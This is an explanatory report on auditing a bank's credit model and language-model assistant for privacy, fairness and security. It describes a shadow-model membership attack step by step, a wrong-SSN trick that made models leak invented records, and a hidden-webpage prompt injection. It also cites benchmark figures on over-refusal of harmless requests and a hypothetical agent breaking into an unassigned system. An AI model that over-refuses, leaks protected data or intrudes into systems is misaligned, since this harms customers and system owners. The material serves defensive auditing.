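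The 2020 paper *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* aimed to stop private training from reducing accuracy more for some groups than for others. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, describe several later methods, including variable clipping limits and different amounts of noise for different groups. They also cite theoretical results showing that a yes-or-no classifier can't be highly accurate, private and fair at once. These methods may narrow the accuracy gap between groups, but a bank shouldn't expect them to close it without some loss of privacy or overall accuracy.

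*Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure that would suit an audit. Each group's accuracy loss is the accuracy of a model trained without noise minus the average accuracy of models trained with it. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' losses. Suppose private training reduces the credit model's accuracy from 91% to 89% for the majority and from 88% to 80% for the minority. The losses are 2 and 8 points, so the gap is 6 points. If 95% of applicants are in the majority, overall accuracy falls by just 2.3 points, and a team that looks only at the overall figure could easily approve the change.

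### What tests on 121 language models found

The bank's assistant depends on a language model, whose properties can interact in other ways. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 language models, in more than 5,000 test runs. They scored each model from 0 to 100 in nine areas:

- truthfulness, meaning a low rate of invented facts
- the security of the computer code it writes
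- safety alignment, meaning refusal of harmful requests and avoidance of harmful text
- willingness to answer harmless requests
- robustness to misleading changes in wording
- resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards
- robustness to unfamiliar styles of writing
- privacy
- fairness

Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues call this a safety tax. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, scored 99.3 for safety alignment but refused about a third of harmless requests. It refused about 80% of one set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. At the bank, such a model might refuse to explain how card fraud works to a customer worried about it.

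Safer models tend to be somewhat less willing to answer harmless requests. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and willingness to answer was −0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between models. The correlation between safety alignment and willingness to answer was −0.22. Developers can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points higher than its predecessor for jailbreak resistance and 15 points higher for answering harmless requests, while its safety alignment score fell by only two points.

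Privacy scores were only weakly related to scores in most other areas. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.13, and six of the eight correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 for jailbreak resistance but only 48.4 for privacy, while GPT-4o scored 51.4 for jailbreak resistance and 91.1 for privacy. Deniz and colleagues conclude that standard safety training is not enough to protect privacy. However, the correlation between privacy and safety alignment was 0.38, about as strong as the one behind the safety tax, so "largely separate" is a fairer description than "independent". A good safety result is still weak evidence about privacy, so an auditor still needs a direct test of privacy.

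Newer models scored lower for privacy than older ones in six of seven comparisons between generations, although one of the drops was only 0.2 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the largest drop, scoring 21.7 points below GPT-4o for privacy but 3.8 points above it overall. However, the model labelled "GPT-5" was GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, while GPT-4o was the full model. The two also differed in training data and safety training, so the result can't show that progress in ability caused the loss. The privacy score also averages four quite different tests, which range from completing email addresses in an old company archive to judging whether sharing a secret would be acceptable.

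The most dramatic result concerns distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger model's output. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9 on sentences reworded to mislead it, but a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B scored only 7.9, whereas a different distillation method made that model more robust. Deniz and colleagues attribute the low scores to training that only copies the larger model's exact text. They argue that the smaller model becomes overconfident because it never receives corrections on its own output, so slightly different wording can change its answer. To support this, they compared the models' internal responses to 50 misleading prompts. The R1 version of Llama produced responses that had almost nothing in common with the original model's, while the version made by the other method produced similar ones.

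That comparison shows a large change inside the model, but it doesn't establish overconfidence as the cause. The distilled Llama also scored 10.0 on sentences rewritten in unfamiliar styles, such as Shakespearean English, where guessing between positive and negative would score about 50. A score that low suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer. The tests cut responses off at 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), which could easily cause such failures in a model that writes out long reasoning first. Another R1-distilled model, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 for misleading wording, so copying R1 doesn't inevitably cause the collapse. Under either explanation, the lesson for auditors is that a model can keep many of its abilities after distillation and still fail badly at something the original did well.

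The tests were also limited to English, and nearly all were black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. AI models scored many of the answers, and the main general-purpose judge, GPT-oss-120B, was one of the models ranked. A second judge gave almost identical scores, with a correlation of 0.985, but two automated judges can make the same mistakes. Deniz and colleagues tested the commercial models in late 2025, and the developers have since released newer ones. The rankings are therefore a poor guide to which model to buy now, though the case for testing several properties together is less likely to become outdated.

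### A single trust score

Buyers and boards like a single overall score. Deniz and colleagues gave all nine areas equal weight in their default ranking, and GPT-5 mini came first with 81.8. They then reranked the top 15 models with weights for five specific uses.

| Intended use | Areas with extra weight | Highest-ranked model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | GPT-5 mini |
| Healthcare | Truthfulness, privacy and safety | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
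| Writing code | Code security and resistance to attack | GPT-5 mini |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, answering harmless requests and unfamiliar wording | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Content moderation | Safety, jailbreak resistance and answering harmless requests | GPT-5 mini |
| Research | Privacy, fairness and truthfulness | GPT-4o |

GPT-4o ranked first with the weights for research and 14th with the weights for writing code, although its test results were the same. On average, 27% of the pairs of models swapped places between one set of weights and another. Deniz and colleagues chose these weights themselves, so they also tried 10,000 random sets. One of the same four models came first in 82% of them, so the weighted average can separate strong models from weak ones. It is much less useful for choosing between strong models, which is the choice a bank is likely to face.

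The main problem with a weighted average, whatever the weights, is that a good result in one area can make up for a bad result in another. A model's excellent code doesn't help a customer whose address it has leaked. The "customer chatbot" weights would favour Gemini 3 Flash for the bank's assistant, even though its privacy score was 26 points below GPT-4o's. The bank could instead decide in advance the lowest score it will accept for each property. If it set that minimum at 60 in every area, GPT-4o would fail on jailbreaks, despite ranking first for research.

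Even the score for one property can hide a failure. Qwen3.5-27B's safety alignment score of 85.6 is the average of nine tests. The model scored at least 98.8 on seven of them, and 42.2 and 31.4 on the other two. GPT-4o withstood 84% of one set of ready-made jailbreaks but only 5% of jailbreaks in which another language model kept rewriting the request. An audit report that gives an average should also give the worst result and name the test that produced it.

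### Protections that work together

Some protections help each other. Adding noise during training limits the influence of unusual records, so it can also reduce the harm from poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad records in the training data. Experimental results are mixed, and the benefit may depend on the training settings. Adversarial training can make the reasons for a model's predictions easier to interpret. Fairness training makes predictions for different groups more alike, which can make it harder to infer a person's race or sex from those predictions.

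Duddu, Zhang and Asokan looked for a quick way to tell which defences an organisation can combine. Two defences can conflict if the later one undoes changes made by the earlier one, or if one relies on a weakness that the other removes. For example, some developers hide a watermark in a model by training it to give a secret response to a particular pattern, so that they can recognise a stolen copy. A poisoning attack can plant the same kind of secret response, so a defence against poisoning may remove the watermark. In the researchers' tests, one such defence cut recognition of the watermark from almost 100% to about 10%.

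They turned these ideas into a short series of yes-or-no questions and tried them on 30 pairs of defences that nobody had tested together. They tested most pairs on two image datasets, but tested pairs that included fairness training on only one, because the other had no information such as a person's sex. After some tuning, 23 pairs worked in every test and seven conflicted. The questions correctly predicted the result for all 23 working pairs and five of the seven conflicts, a balanced accuracy of 86%. A simpler rule, which allows a combination only when the defences act at different stages of development, had a balanced accuracy of 36%. Some combinations of three defences also worked, including adversarial training, explanations and a watermark in the model's answers.

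This is good evidence that conflict isn't universal, but the sample leaves out some of the hardest cases. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan excluded the ten pairs in which both defences change the training process itself, including fairness training combined with either differential privacy or adversarial training. They also checked only whether each defence still worked for its own purpose, not whether the pair increased a third risk.

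The two conflicts that the questions missed matter most to an auditor, who would be falsely reassured that the defences work together. In one, engineers trained a model to resist misleading changes to its inputs, then removed some of its parameters to counter poisoning. On photographs of faces, the model's accuracy under attack fell from 37% to zero, and further tuning of the settings didn't fix it. A bank that relied on the questions alone would have combined the two defences and lost its protection against misleading inputs.

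### Retesting after a fix

Given these results, auditors should retest after any fix, checking both the property it was meant to improve and every property it is known to affect. The table lists side effects from the experiments described here and from the wider survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan.

| Change to the model | Possible side effect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership inference becomes easier, and robustness may differ more between groups | A membership attack, and accuracy under attack for each group |
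| Noisy training for differential privacy | Small groups lose more accuracy, and misleading inputs may work better | Accuracy for each group, and resistance to misleading inputs |
| Removing unusual training records | The software discards too many minority records, and the model memorises others instead | The share of each group removed, and a membership attack |
| Fairness training | The model memorises some minority records, and overall accuracy falls | A membership attack on minority records, and overall accuracy |
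| Training to refuse harmful requests | The model refuses more harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| Distillation, compression or training for a new task | Several properties change, in different directions | All six properties |

The last row covers changes engineers may regard as routine. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, compressed language models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 families by replacing large tables of numbers with smaller ones. After they halved the size of one Llama-2 model, it reproduced fewer email addresses from its training data and often handled misleading wording better. But it leaked personal details from the current conversation more often, except when the prompt contained examples of leaking. Its moral judgements also became less accurate, and two of the three compression methods noticeably reduced fairness. An auditor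 who ran only the training-data test would have reported that compression improved privacy.

Training a model for a new task can do more damage. Asante and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model descriptions of immoral acts, together with instructions meant to override its ethical judgement. The model labelled 10.2% of the acts "not wrong" before further training on mathematics, and 91.8% afterwards. The test measured the model's stated judgement, not whether it would help with such acts, and the model is old. Still, few people would expect to have to retest a model's ethical judgement after training it on mathematics.

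For the retest, the bank should keep the old model as a baseline and test both versions on the same data. It should set the largest acceptable loss and choose a fairness measure before anyone sees the results, since different fairness measures can conflict. Noisy training produces a slightly different model each time, so results from a single run may be misleading. Having few examples makes a small group hard to measure as well as hard to learn from. With 50 minority applicants in the test data and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the test could easily miss the 8-point loss in the earlier example. With 1,000 minority applicants, the margin is about 2.5 points.

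Many of these side effects are fairly easy to see once somebody measures both properties. A table of accuracy by group, for example, would show the damage from noisy training. But often nobody's job includes running the second test. The privacy team can correctly report that the noise meets its chosen ε, and the data scientists can correctly report that overall accuracy barely moved, without either team checking accuracy by group. The change record should therefore name the person who will retest the other properties, and the organisation should not release the new model until that person has signed.

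The rule misses side effects that nobody has discovered yet. The survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan covers seven defences and eight risks, or 56 pairings. Earlier researchers had left 14 of these unexplored, and the survey's own experiments tested two of the 14. For a system that can seriously harm people, the bank should add a short test of every property after each major change, including properties with no known connection to the change. When the test reveals an unexpected side effect, the bank can add a row to the table.

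## What transparency reveals about people and systems

A bank can weaken privacy or security by telling people more about its credit model, even if the model doesn't change. "More transparency" is too vague for an auditor to assess, because a refused applicant and a regulator need different information. An auditor can instead treat transparency as several flows of information and ask who receives each one, what they learn and what else it exposes. The bank's four main flows are explanations of individual decisions, technical documentation, activity logs and published test results.

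### Explanations of single decisions

A refused applicant wants to know which facts counted against her. One way to find out is to calculate how much the model's output would change if each fact changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient of the output with respect to her data.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that gradients can help with membership inference. The attacker already has a person's record and takes four steps:

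1. Train a "shadow" model on similar data, so that the attacker knows which records it learned from.
2. Measure the spread of each explanation φ by adding up the squared differences between its numbers and their average μ: Var(φ) = Σ(φᵢ − μ)².
3. Choose the threshold that best separates the shadow model's training records from other records.
4. Submit the person's record to the real model, and guess that it was in the training data if the spread is below the threshold.

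The model is usually more confident about its training records, so small changes to them barely move the output and the numbers in their explanations are close to zero. New records more often lie near the boundary between approval and refusal, where small changes affect the output more. Suppose one applicant's explanation is (0.02, −0.01, 0.01), with a spread of about 0.0005, and a second applicant's is (0.9, −0.6, 0.3), with a spread of 1.14. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker would guess that only the first applicant was in the training data.

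Shokri and colleagues ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. Half the records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, which had 600 and 6,170 features per record. Both models had overfitted. The hospital model classified 98% of its training records correctly, but only 52% of new ones. On census records, where the model was 85% accurate on both training and new records, no attack beat guessing. The explanation attack also failed on images, even though those models had overfitted, because the spread varied too much from image to image.

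The census data is probably the closest match to the bank's credit model, which uses a modest number of facts about each applicant. That is mildly reassuring about gradients, but another method reveals training records directly, because it explains a decision by showing the past cases that influenced it most. When Shokri and colleagues requested the five most influential cases for each training record in a set of diabetes patients, 63% of the records appeared in their own explanations. The figure was 100% for children under ten, who made up only 0.2% of the data. Minorities were often more exposed, but in the census data Black people's records appeared less often than average.

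Gradients can also help someone copy a model. If a score is a weighted sum of facts about the applicant, its gradient is the list of weights. Logistic regression turns such a sum into a probability p, and each weight equals the corresponding gradient divided by p(1 − p). If the approval probability is 0.8 and the gradient for income is 0.32, the weight on income is 0.32 ÷ 0.16 = 2. Someone who has the gradients and the prediction for one applicant can therefore work out the whole model.

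In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) tested whether gradients, which are used to explain predictions, make neural networks easier to copy. Building a 95% accurate copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits took 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 ordinary predictions. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of requests about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over many slightly altered inputs made almost no difference to copying, although it defeated Shokri and colleagues' membership attacks, which try to identify whose data a model was trained on. A bank therefore can't assume that an explanation method that protects borrowers' privacy will also prevent its model from being copied.

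A refusal letter might tell an applicant that an extra €200 of monthly income would have changed the decision, which reveals a point near the model's decision boundary. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, 1,000 requests for this kind of explanation were enough to build a copy of a census model that matched the original's outputs about 93% of the time. In another, an attack on home-loan data identified about 5% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records, but several tests on other data did little better than chance. The review recommends comparing each attack with the same attack run without explanations, because a better algorithm can account for part of the improvement.

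A letter can also expose the person who receives it. Suppose each euro of monthly income adds 0.01 points to a linear score, and the bank explains scores relative to an average income of €3,000. Anyone who knows this and finds a letter showing "income: −8 points" can calculate that the applicant earns €2,200. Researchers have reconstructed people's data from similar reports produced with commercial services from Google and Microsoft, though usually only approximately. Differential privacy during training doesn't prevent this, because the applicant's record may not have been in the training data. The bank should protect the letter as carefully as the application.

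*DeepLeak* (Oksuz et al., 2026) reports that combining clipping, masking and noise reduced leakage through membership inference by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. The bank would have to test separately whether these changes prevent copying.

### When a language model shows its reasoning

Those early experiments used small classifiers. Membership inference has proved harder on language models, which typically see each training text only about once. Researchers often measure an attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that even strong attacks stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), no attack did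 significantly better than 0.5 on the Pythia family of small and medium-sized models.

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some developers show this reasoning to users. In *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's reasoning tends to sound like recall when it continues a familiar text and more hesitant when the text is unfamiliar. Using this difference to infer whether a text was in the training data improved attack accuracy by up to 23.8%. But in their pilot test, the texts from outside the training data came from books published after May 2025 and the others from older books, so some of the hesitation may reflect newer subjects or less famous books rather than absence from the training data.

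Customer records that the bank's assistant reads during a conversation are a more immediate problem. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented records of three people and told them to disclose each record only to its owner. One of the three then asked for another's data. Among models that reason before answering, 3% to 49% of replies contained protected data only in the reasoning. Switching on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's final answers that leaked data from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies exposed data in the reasoning, the final answer or both.

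Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models likewise used personal data in their reasoning 19% to 78% of the time, despite instructions to use placeholders. Filters can remove some of it, but *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) found no filter that worked best for every model. A filter that looks for names and numbers would also miss indirect leaks. When Otroshi Shahreza asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one, so an attacker could treat a refusal as evidence of a diagnosis.

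Hiding the reasoning keeps these records from the user but protects them less against copying. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the answers and short summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model. A smaller model scored 52.4% on a mathematics test after learning from the reconstructions, compared with 16.4% after learning from the answers and summaries alone.

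Part of that gain could have come from DeepSeek-R1, an open model that supplied example reasoning for the reconstruction. An experiment with a much weaker model in that role gives better evidence of copying. A model trained on the resulting reconstructions scored 31.6% on a science and mathematics test, while one trained on the weaker model's own reasoning scored 19.7%.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. A supplier can reasonably hide its model's reasoning from the public to prevent copying, but that risk is a weak reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

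### Technical documentation

Technical documentation explains what a system is for, how its developer built and tested it, and where it performs badly. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as optional and too slow for the pace at which they work, so missing documentation is probably a more common problem than documentation that reveals too much.

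A complete technical file is useful to an attacker because it contains the target's design and training settings, which the shadow-model attack assumes the attacker knows. However, keeping the design secret provides only modest protection. Milli and colleagues could copy some models even after choosing the wrong type of network.

A simplified model published to show the public how the real one works can reveal more about who was in the training data than the real one does. Oksuz and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened. The organisation can't recall the simplified model once people have downloaded it, so it has to test the model's privacy before publishing it.

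The simplest solution is to write three versions of the system's documentation. The public version can cover the system's purpose, main data sources and known weaknesses. The version for loan officers also needs to explain when to distrust a score. The full version, with settings, code and data samples, can go to regulators and auditors in confidence. Invented records can usually replace real ones as examples in all three.

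### Activity logs

If a customer complains that the bank's assistant showed her someone else's balance, investigators need to know the time, the model version, the instructions the assistant received, the accounts it opened and the reply it gave. They also need to identify the other customer so that the bank can warn him. But a full log of every conversation would also contain what thousands of customers said about debt, illness and divorce.

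The EU AI Act generally requires organisations to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Organisations can comply with both if they decide what data they would need for an investigation before they start recording.

Logs of a model's reasoning deserve special attention because they can contain records that were left out of its final answers. Otroshi Shahreza tested whether a model would still reveal another person's record when the system no longer had the record but kept the earlier reasoning. In conversations where that reasoning contained a hidden leak, one model repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 follow-up replies. A bank that deletes a customer's record but keeps the assistant's reasoning may therefore still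 hold the customer's data.

Three remedies reduce the risk in different ways:

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness | Cost to an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention limits | Nobody can steal or misuse deleted data | Data remains exposed until deletion | Evidence disappears if an incident comes to light late |
| Pseudonyms | Staff can follow one customer's activity without seeing a name | Customers type names and other clues into conversations | Small, if an authorised person can restore the identity |
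| Access tiers | Only people with a reason can read sensitive details | An intruder may bypass the controls, and authorised staff may misuse them | Delay while investigators obtain approval |

Pseudonyms often fail because they are poorly designed. Some organisations replace an account number with a hash, a code that a fixed formula produces from the number. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, so an attacker who knows the formula can try them all. A random code is safer if the organisation stores the list linking codes to customers separately. The organisation must still treat the log as personal data because it can use the list to identify customers.

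The bank will probably need all three remedies, but it can apply them to different parts of the log. It could keep a short event record (time, model version, accounts opened and customer code) for a year and delete the conversation text after 60 days. Investigators could pause deletion for conversations linked to a suspected incident. The bank can use past incidents to choose the limit. If 38 of its last 40 incidents were discovered within 45 days, a 60-day limit would have preserved the text for at least those 38.

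### Published test results

Published results let customers compare systems and let researchers check a developer's claims, but they can also show attackers what works. Otroshi Shahreza describes a one-sentence trick in which the user gives the model a wrong social security number for someone and asks it to correct the mistake. The smaller version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, disclosed protected data in 96% of such requests, compared with 26% of direct requests. For the larger version, the figures were 95% and 4%.

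Anyone can repeat this trick, but publishing it also helps organisations that use these models. A stricter instruction cut the leak rate of Qwen3 32B from 66% to 21%, but reduced those of the two Apertus models only to 93% and 88%. A bank that tried only direct requests might have thought the larger Apertus model fairly safe. Publishing was reasonable because the records were invented, the trick was easy to discover, and many organisations run their own copies of open models and need to know about it.

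Publishing the exact prompts that trigger an unrepaired fault in the bank's own assistant would help thieves before customers could protect themselves. Security researchers usually report such a fault privately, agree a deadline for the repair and publish afterwards. The deadline prevents the company from suppressing the finding. The public report can then give the type of fault, its severity and the repair date without including a working attack. Keeping some test questions private also prevents developers from training a model to pass them.

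Even a fairness table can reveal a decision about one person. Suppose the bank reports that it approved 9 of 20 applicants from a small ethnic group, then publishes a corrected figure of 9 of 21. Anyone who knows which applicant the bank left out of the first count can tell that it refused her. The bank should set a minimum group size and compare each new table with earlier ones before publishing it.

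### Testing for bias without knowing people's groups

Conversely, privacy rules can stop the bank from obtaining the information that transparency requires when it tests for bias. To compare approval rates between ethnic groups, the bank needs to know the ethnicity of many applicants.

Suppose the true approval rates are 60% and 55%. A standard test allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

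n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, the bank needs about 30,600 applications to reach that number, even if it knows everyone's ethnicity.

The GDPR doesn't treat sex as a special category of data, so the bank can record it if it has an ordinary legal basis. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories. Article 9 prohibits the bank from using them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which is difficult to show if applicants fear that the bank could reject them for refusing to answer.

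Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use special-category data where it is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The developer must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the developer applies strong security and privacy measures such as pseudonyms.
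- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data was not enough.

The bank develops its own credit model, so it could use this permission. But the article doesn't oblige applicants to reveal their ethnicity, and the bank must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. The original permission didn't cover the assistant, which is not high-risk.

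The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission had proposed moving the permission into a new Article 4a and extending it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. It also wanted to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep "strictly necessary". A bank that relies on the wider permission should check the amended text, and would be prudent to meet the "strictly necessary" test anyway. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

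Where the bank can't obtain people's ethnicity directly, one of its three main alternatives is to estimate it from proxies such as surname and postcode. This covers all applicants but makes mistakes. Suppose 80% of the people in each estimated group really belong to it, and the mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions. Approval rates of 60% and 55% would then appear as 59% and 56%. The gap would appear to be 3 points instead of 5, and the bank would need about 4,260 people per group to detect it.

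Using proxies for sensitive characteristics doesn't avoid the privacy problem. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can count as special-category data if it indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic. Attackers can also exploit the correlations that make proxies useful. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which attackers inferred race or sex from a model's explanations, even though the developers had removed that information from the data.

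A voluntary survey lets people describe themselves, but some won't answer. If 30% respond, the bank needs about 102,000 applications to reach 1,530 people in the smaller group. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose the bank approves 55% of minority applicants. If 40% of those approved and 30% of those refused answer the survey, the approval rate among minority respondents would be 62%. If response rates in the majority group don't depend on the decision, its approval rate stays at 60%, and the bank would wrongly appear to favour the minority. Asking before the decision removes this particular distortion.

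A trusted intermediary, such as a university or statistics office, could collect applicants' answers about ethnicity and keep them from the bank. The bank would send its decisions under random codes, and the intermediary would return only approval rates for large groups. Applicants might be more willing to answer, but the arrangement costs more and gives another party data it could lose. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 10(5), which bars other parties from accessing data used under its permission. The intermediary would probably have to collect ethnicity itself, with explicit consent or another legal basis.

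A voluntary survey before the decision is probably the best starting point for the bank, which could use an intermediary if few people respond. A proxy test can check the results if the bank has a legal basis for it. The two methods are prone to different errors, so a gap that appears in both deserves more attention than a gap that appears in just one.

### What the bank's auditor should ask for

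| Flow | What to ask for | What would cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Everything an applicant can obtain, including through software, and attack results with and without it | Explanations show past borrowers' records, or nobody has tested for copying |
| Technical documentation | Each version, its intended readers and a list of people who received the full file | The public file contains real records, or loan officers never received the known weaknesses |
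| Activity logs | The reason for recording each field, its deletion date and a search for an invented customer's details after a test conversation | The details remain in the assistant's reasoning after the bank has deleted the customer's record |
| Published test results | The approval for each release, the repair date of each fault and the smallest group shown | A working attack appears before the repair, or the bank has withheld a finding with no deadline |
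| Bias tests | The source and legal basis of the group data, response rates, numbers per group and the smallest gap the test could detect | The bank reports "no bias" from a test too small to find the gap it considers unacceptable |

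## Where safety and security meet

Safety and security staff can disagree about whether to publish a fault in the bank's assistant. Safety staff want customers to know what could hurt them, while security staff want to keep thieves from learning about the fault. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two fields by intent. It defines safety as an AI system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

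In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob recalculates to see whether it matches. Someone who alters the message on purpose may do the same damage as noise, but can also calculate a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

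Some writers do not use intent to separate safety from security. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 treats harm that a user intends as a safety problem, as Brundage and colleagues do. These differing definitions can leave a gap between teams. If the bank's safety team deals only with unintended harm and its security team deals only with attacks on the bank's own systems, neither will look for customers who use the assistant to defraud other people.

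### Three hard cases

Lin and colleagues' definitions of safety and security leave out some kinds of misuse. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to draft a friendly message to an elderly relative, then uses it to talk her out of her savings. Their definition of safety doesn't cover this because the customer intended the harm. Their definition of security requires an adversary who exploits a weakness in the system, and nobody tampered with the assistant or got round its safeguards. They class misuse as a security matter when a user forces a model past its filters, and as a safety matter when the system's own shortcomings cause harm in ordinary use. Neither applies here, because the system worked properly and the customer didn't bypass its filters.

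When planted text misleads an agent, both definitions apply. Suppose the bank's assistant can open a shop's website to help a customer identify a payment, and a fraudster has hidden instructions on the page that make the assistant reveal the customer's balance. This is a security breach because the fraudster attacked on purpose. Lin and colleagues also describe an overly trusting model as a safety weakness that makes such attacks easier. The bank's security team can restrict which pages the assistant opens and what it sends out, but only the language-model company can train the model to be less trusting. Each could reasonably think the other is responsible for the real repair.

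Intent is least helpful for telling safety from security when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. For the developer, this is a safety failure because it didn't want the intrusion, but the company that owns the system has to respond as it would to a criminal. An incident team can't settle whether the agent has intentions of its own while it is responding. An auditor will learn more by asking who could have stopped each step and whether they knew it was their job.

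### The conscience fallacy

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, distinguishes safety from security by who sets the limit. The ISO/IEC guide that Singhal relies on defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and society's current values determine how much is tolerable. Security means enforcing a policy in which the owner of a system divides its possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach.

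Safety applies to the whole system, including the people who use it, while security staff often enforce a policy around a single component. Safety engineers can stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change, but security staff have no natural stopping point because attackers adapt. By these definitions, the bank's assistant would be secure if it never opened an account without a login, but it could still be unsafe if it encouraged customers in debt to borrow more.

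Singhal applies this distinction to frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which frontier developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise safeguards for any model that crosses one. California requires large frontier developers to publish them. Singhal argues that these frameworks provide security but call it safety. The developer sets the thresholds, puts safeguards around the model, and judges those safeguards by whether the model stays within its limits. Even the categories for biological, chemical and cyber risks measure what a model can do and how tightly the company contains it. They don't establish whether society would accept the remaining risk.

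The "conscience" of the title is a model's trained judgement about what to refuse. It comes from the people who produced the training data, ranked the model's answers and wrote its guiding principles. The fallacy is to believe that a system is safe because its most visible component has such a conscience. A model has only its input to go on, so it can't check a customer's real purpose or what other software does with its answer. Singhal also objects to the phrase "went rogue", because it blames the machine for something people failed to foresee, and so people stop looking for who is responsible too early.

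Developers mostly judge their own risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU AI Act, uses legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so an auditor has to state which definition a finding relies on.

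The premise about scope is weaker. Singhal accepts that the frameworks already assess risks in deployment and assign responsibilities within the company, and regards this as the strongest objection to the argument. Singhal replies that the developer still chooses which risks to assess, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

That complaint about accountability is serious, but it doesn't turn safety into security. If a factory set its own limit for toxic fumes, people would be right to distrust the limit, but it would still be about workers' health. A threshold for help with biological weapons is likewise about harm, whoever sets it. The contrast in stopping points is also smaller than it looks, since companies routinely accept remaining security risks that they judge to be small.

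A narrower version of the argument still holds. Even if a model stays within its developer's limits, the combined risk from the model, its users and the surrounding software may still be intolerable. Singhal makes no claim about how well the safeguards work.

### When the two disciplines want opposite things

Lin and colleagues point out that fixing a safety fault can create a security weakness. Besides the dispute over publishing faults, two more conflicts arise in running almost any system.

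Safety and security can conflict over whether a system should shut down when something goes wrong. If the login check fails, security staff want the system to stop, because it might otherwise admit anyone. Safety staff would agree about an industrial saw but not about a hospital ventilator. Attackers can also easily switch off a system that stops at the first sign of trouble.

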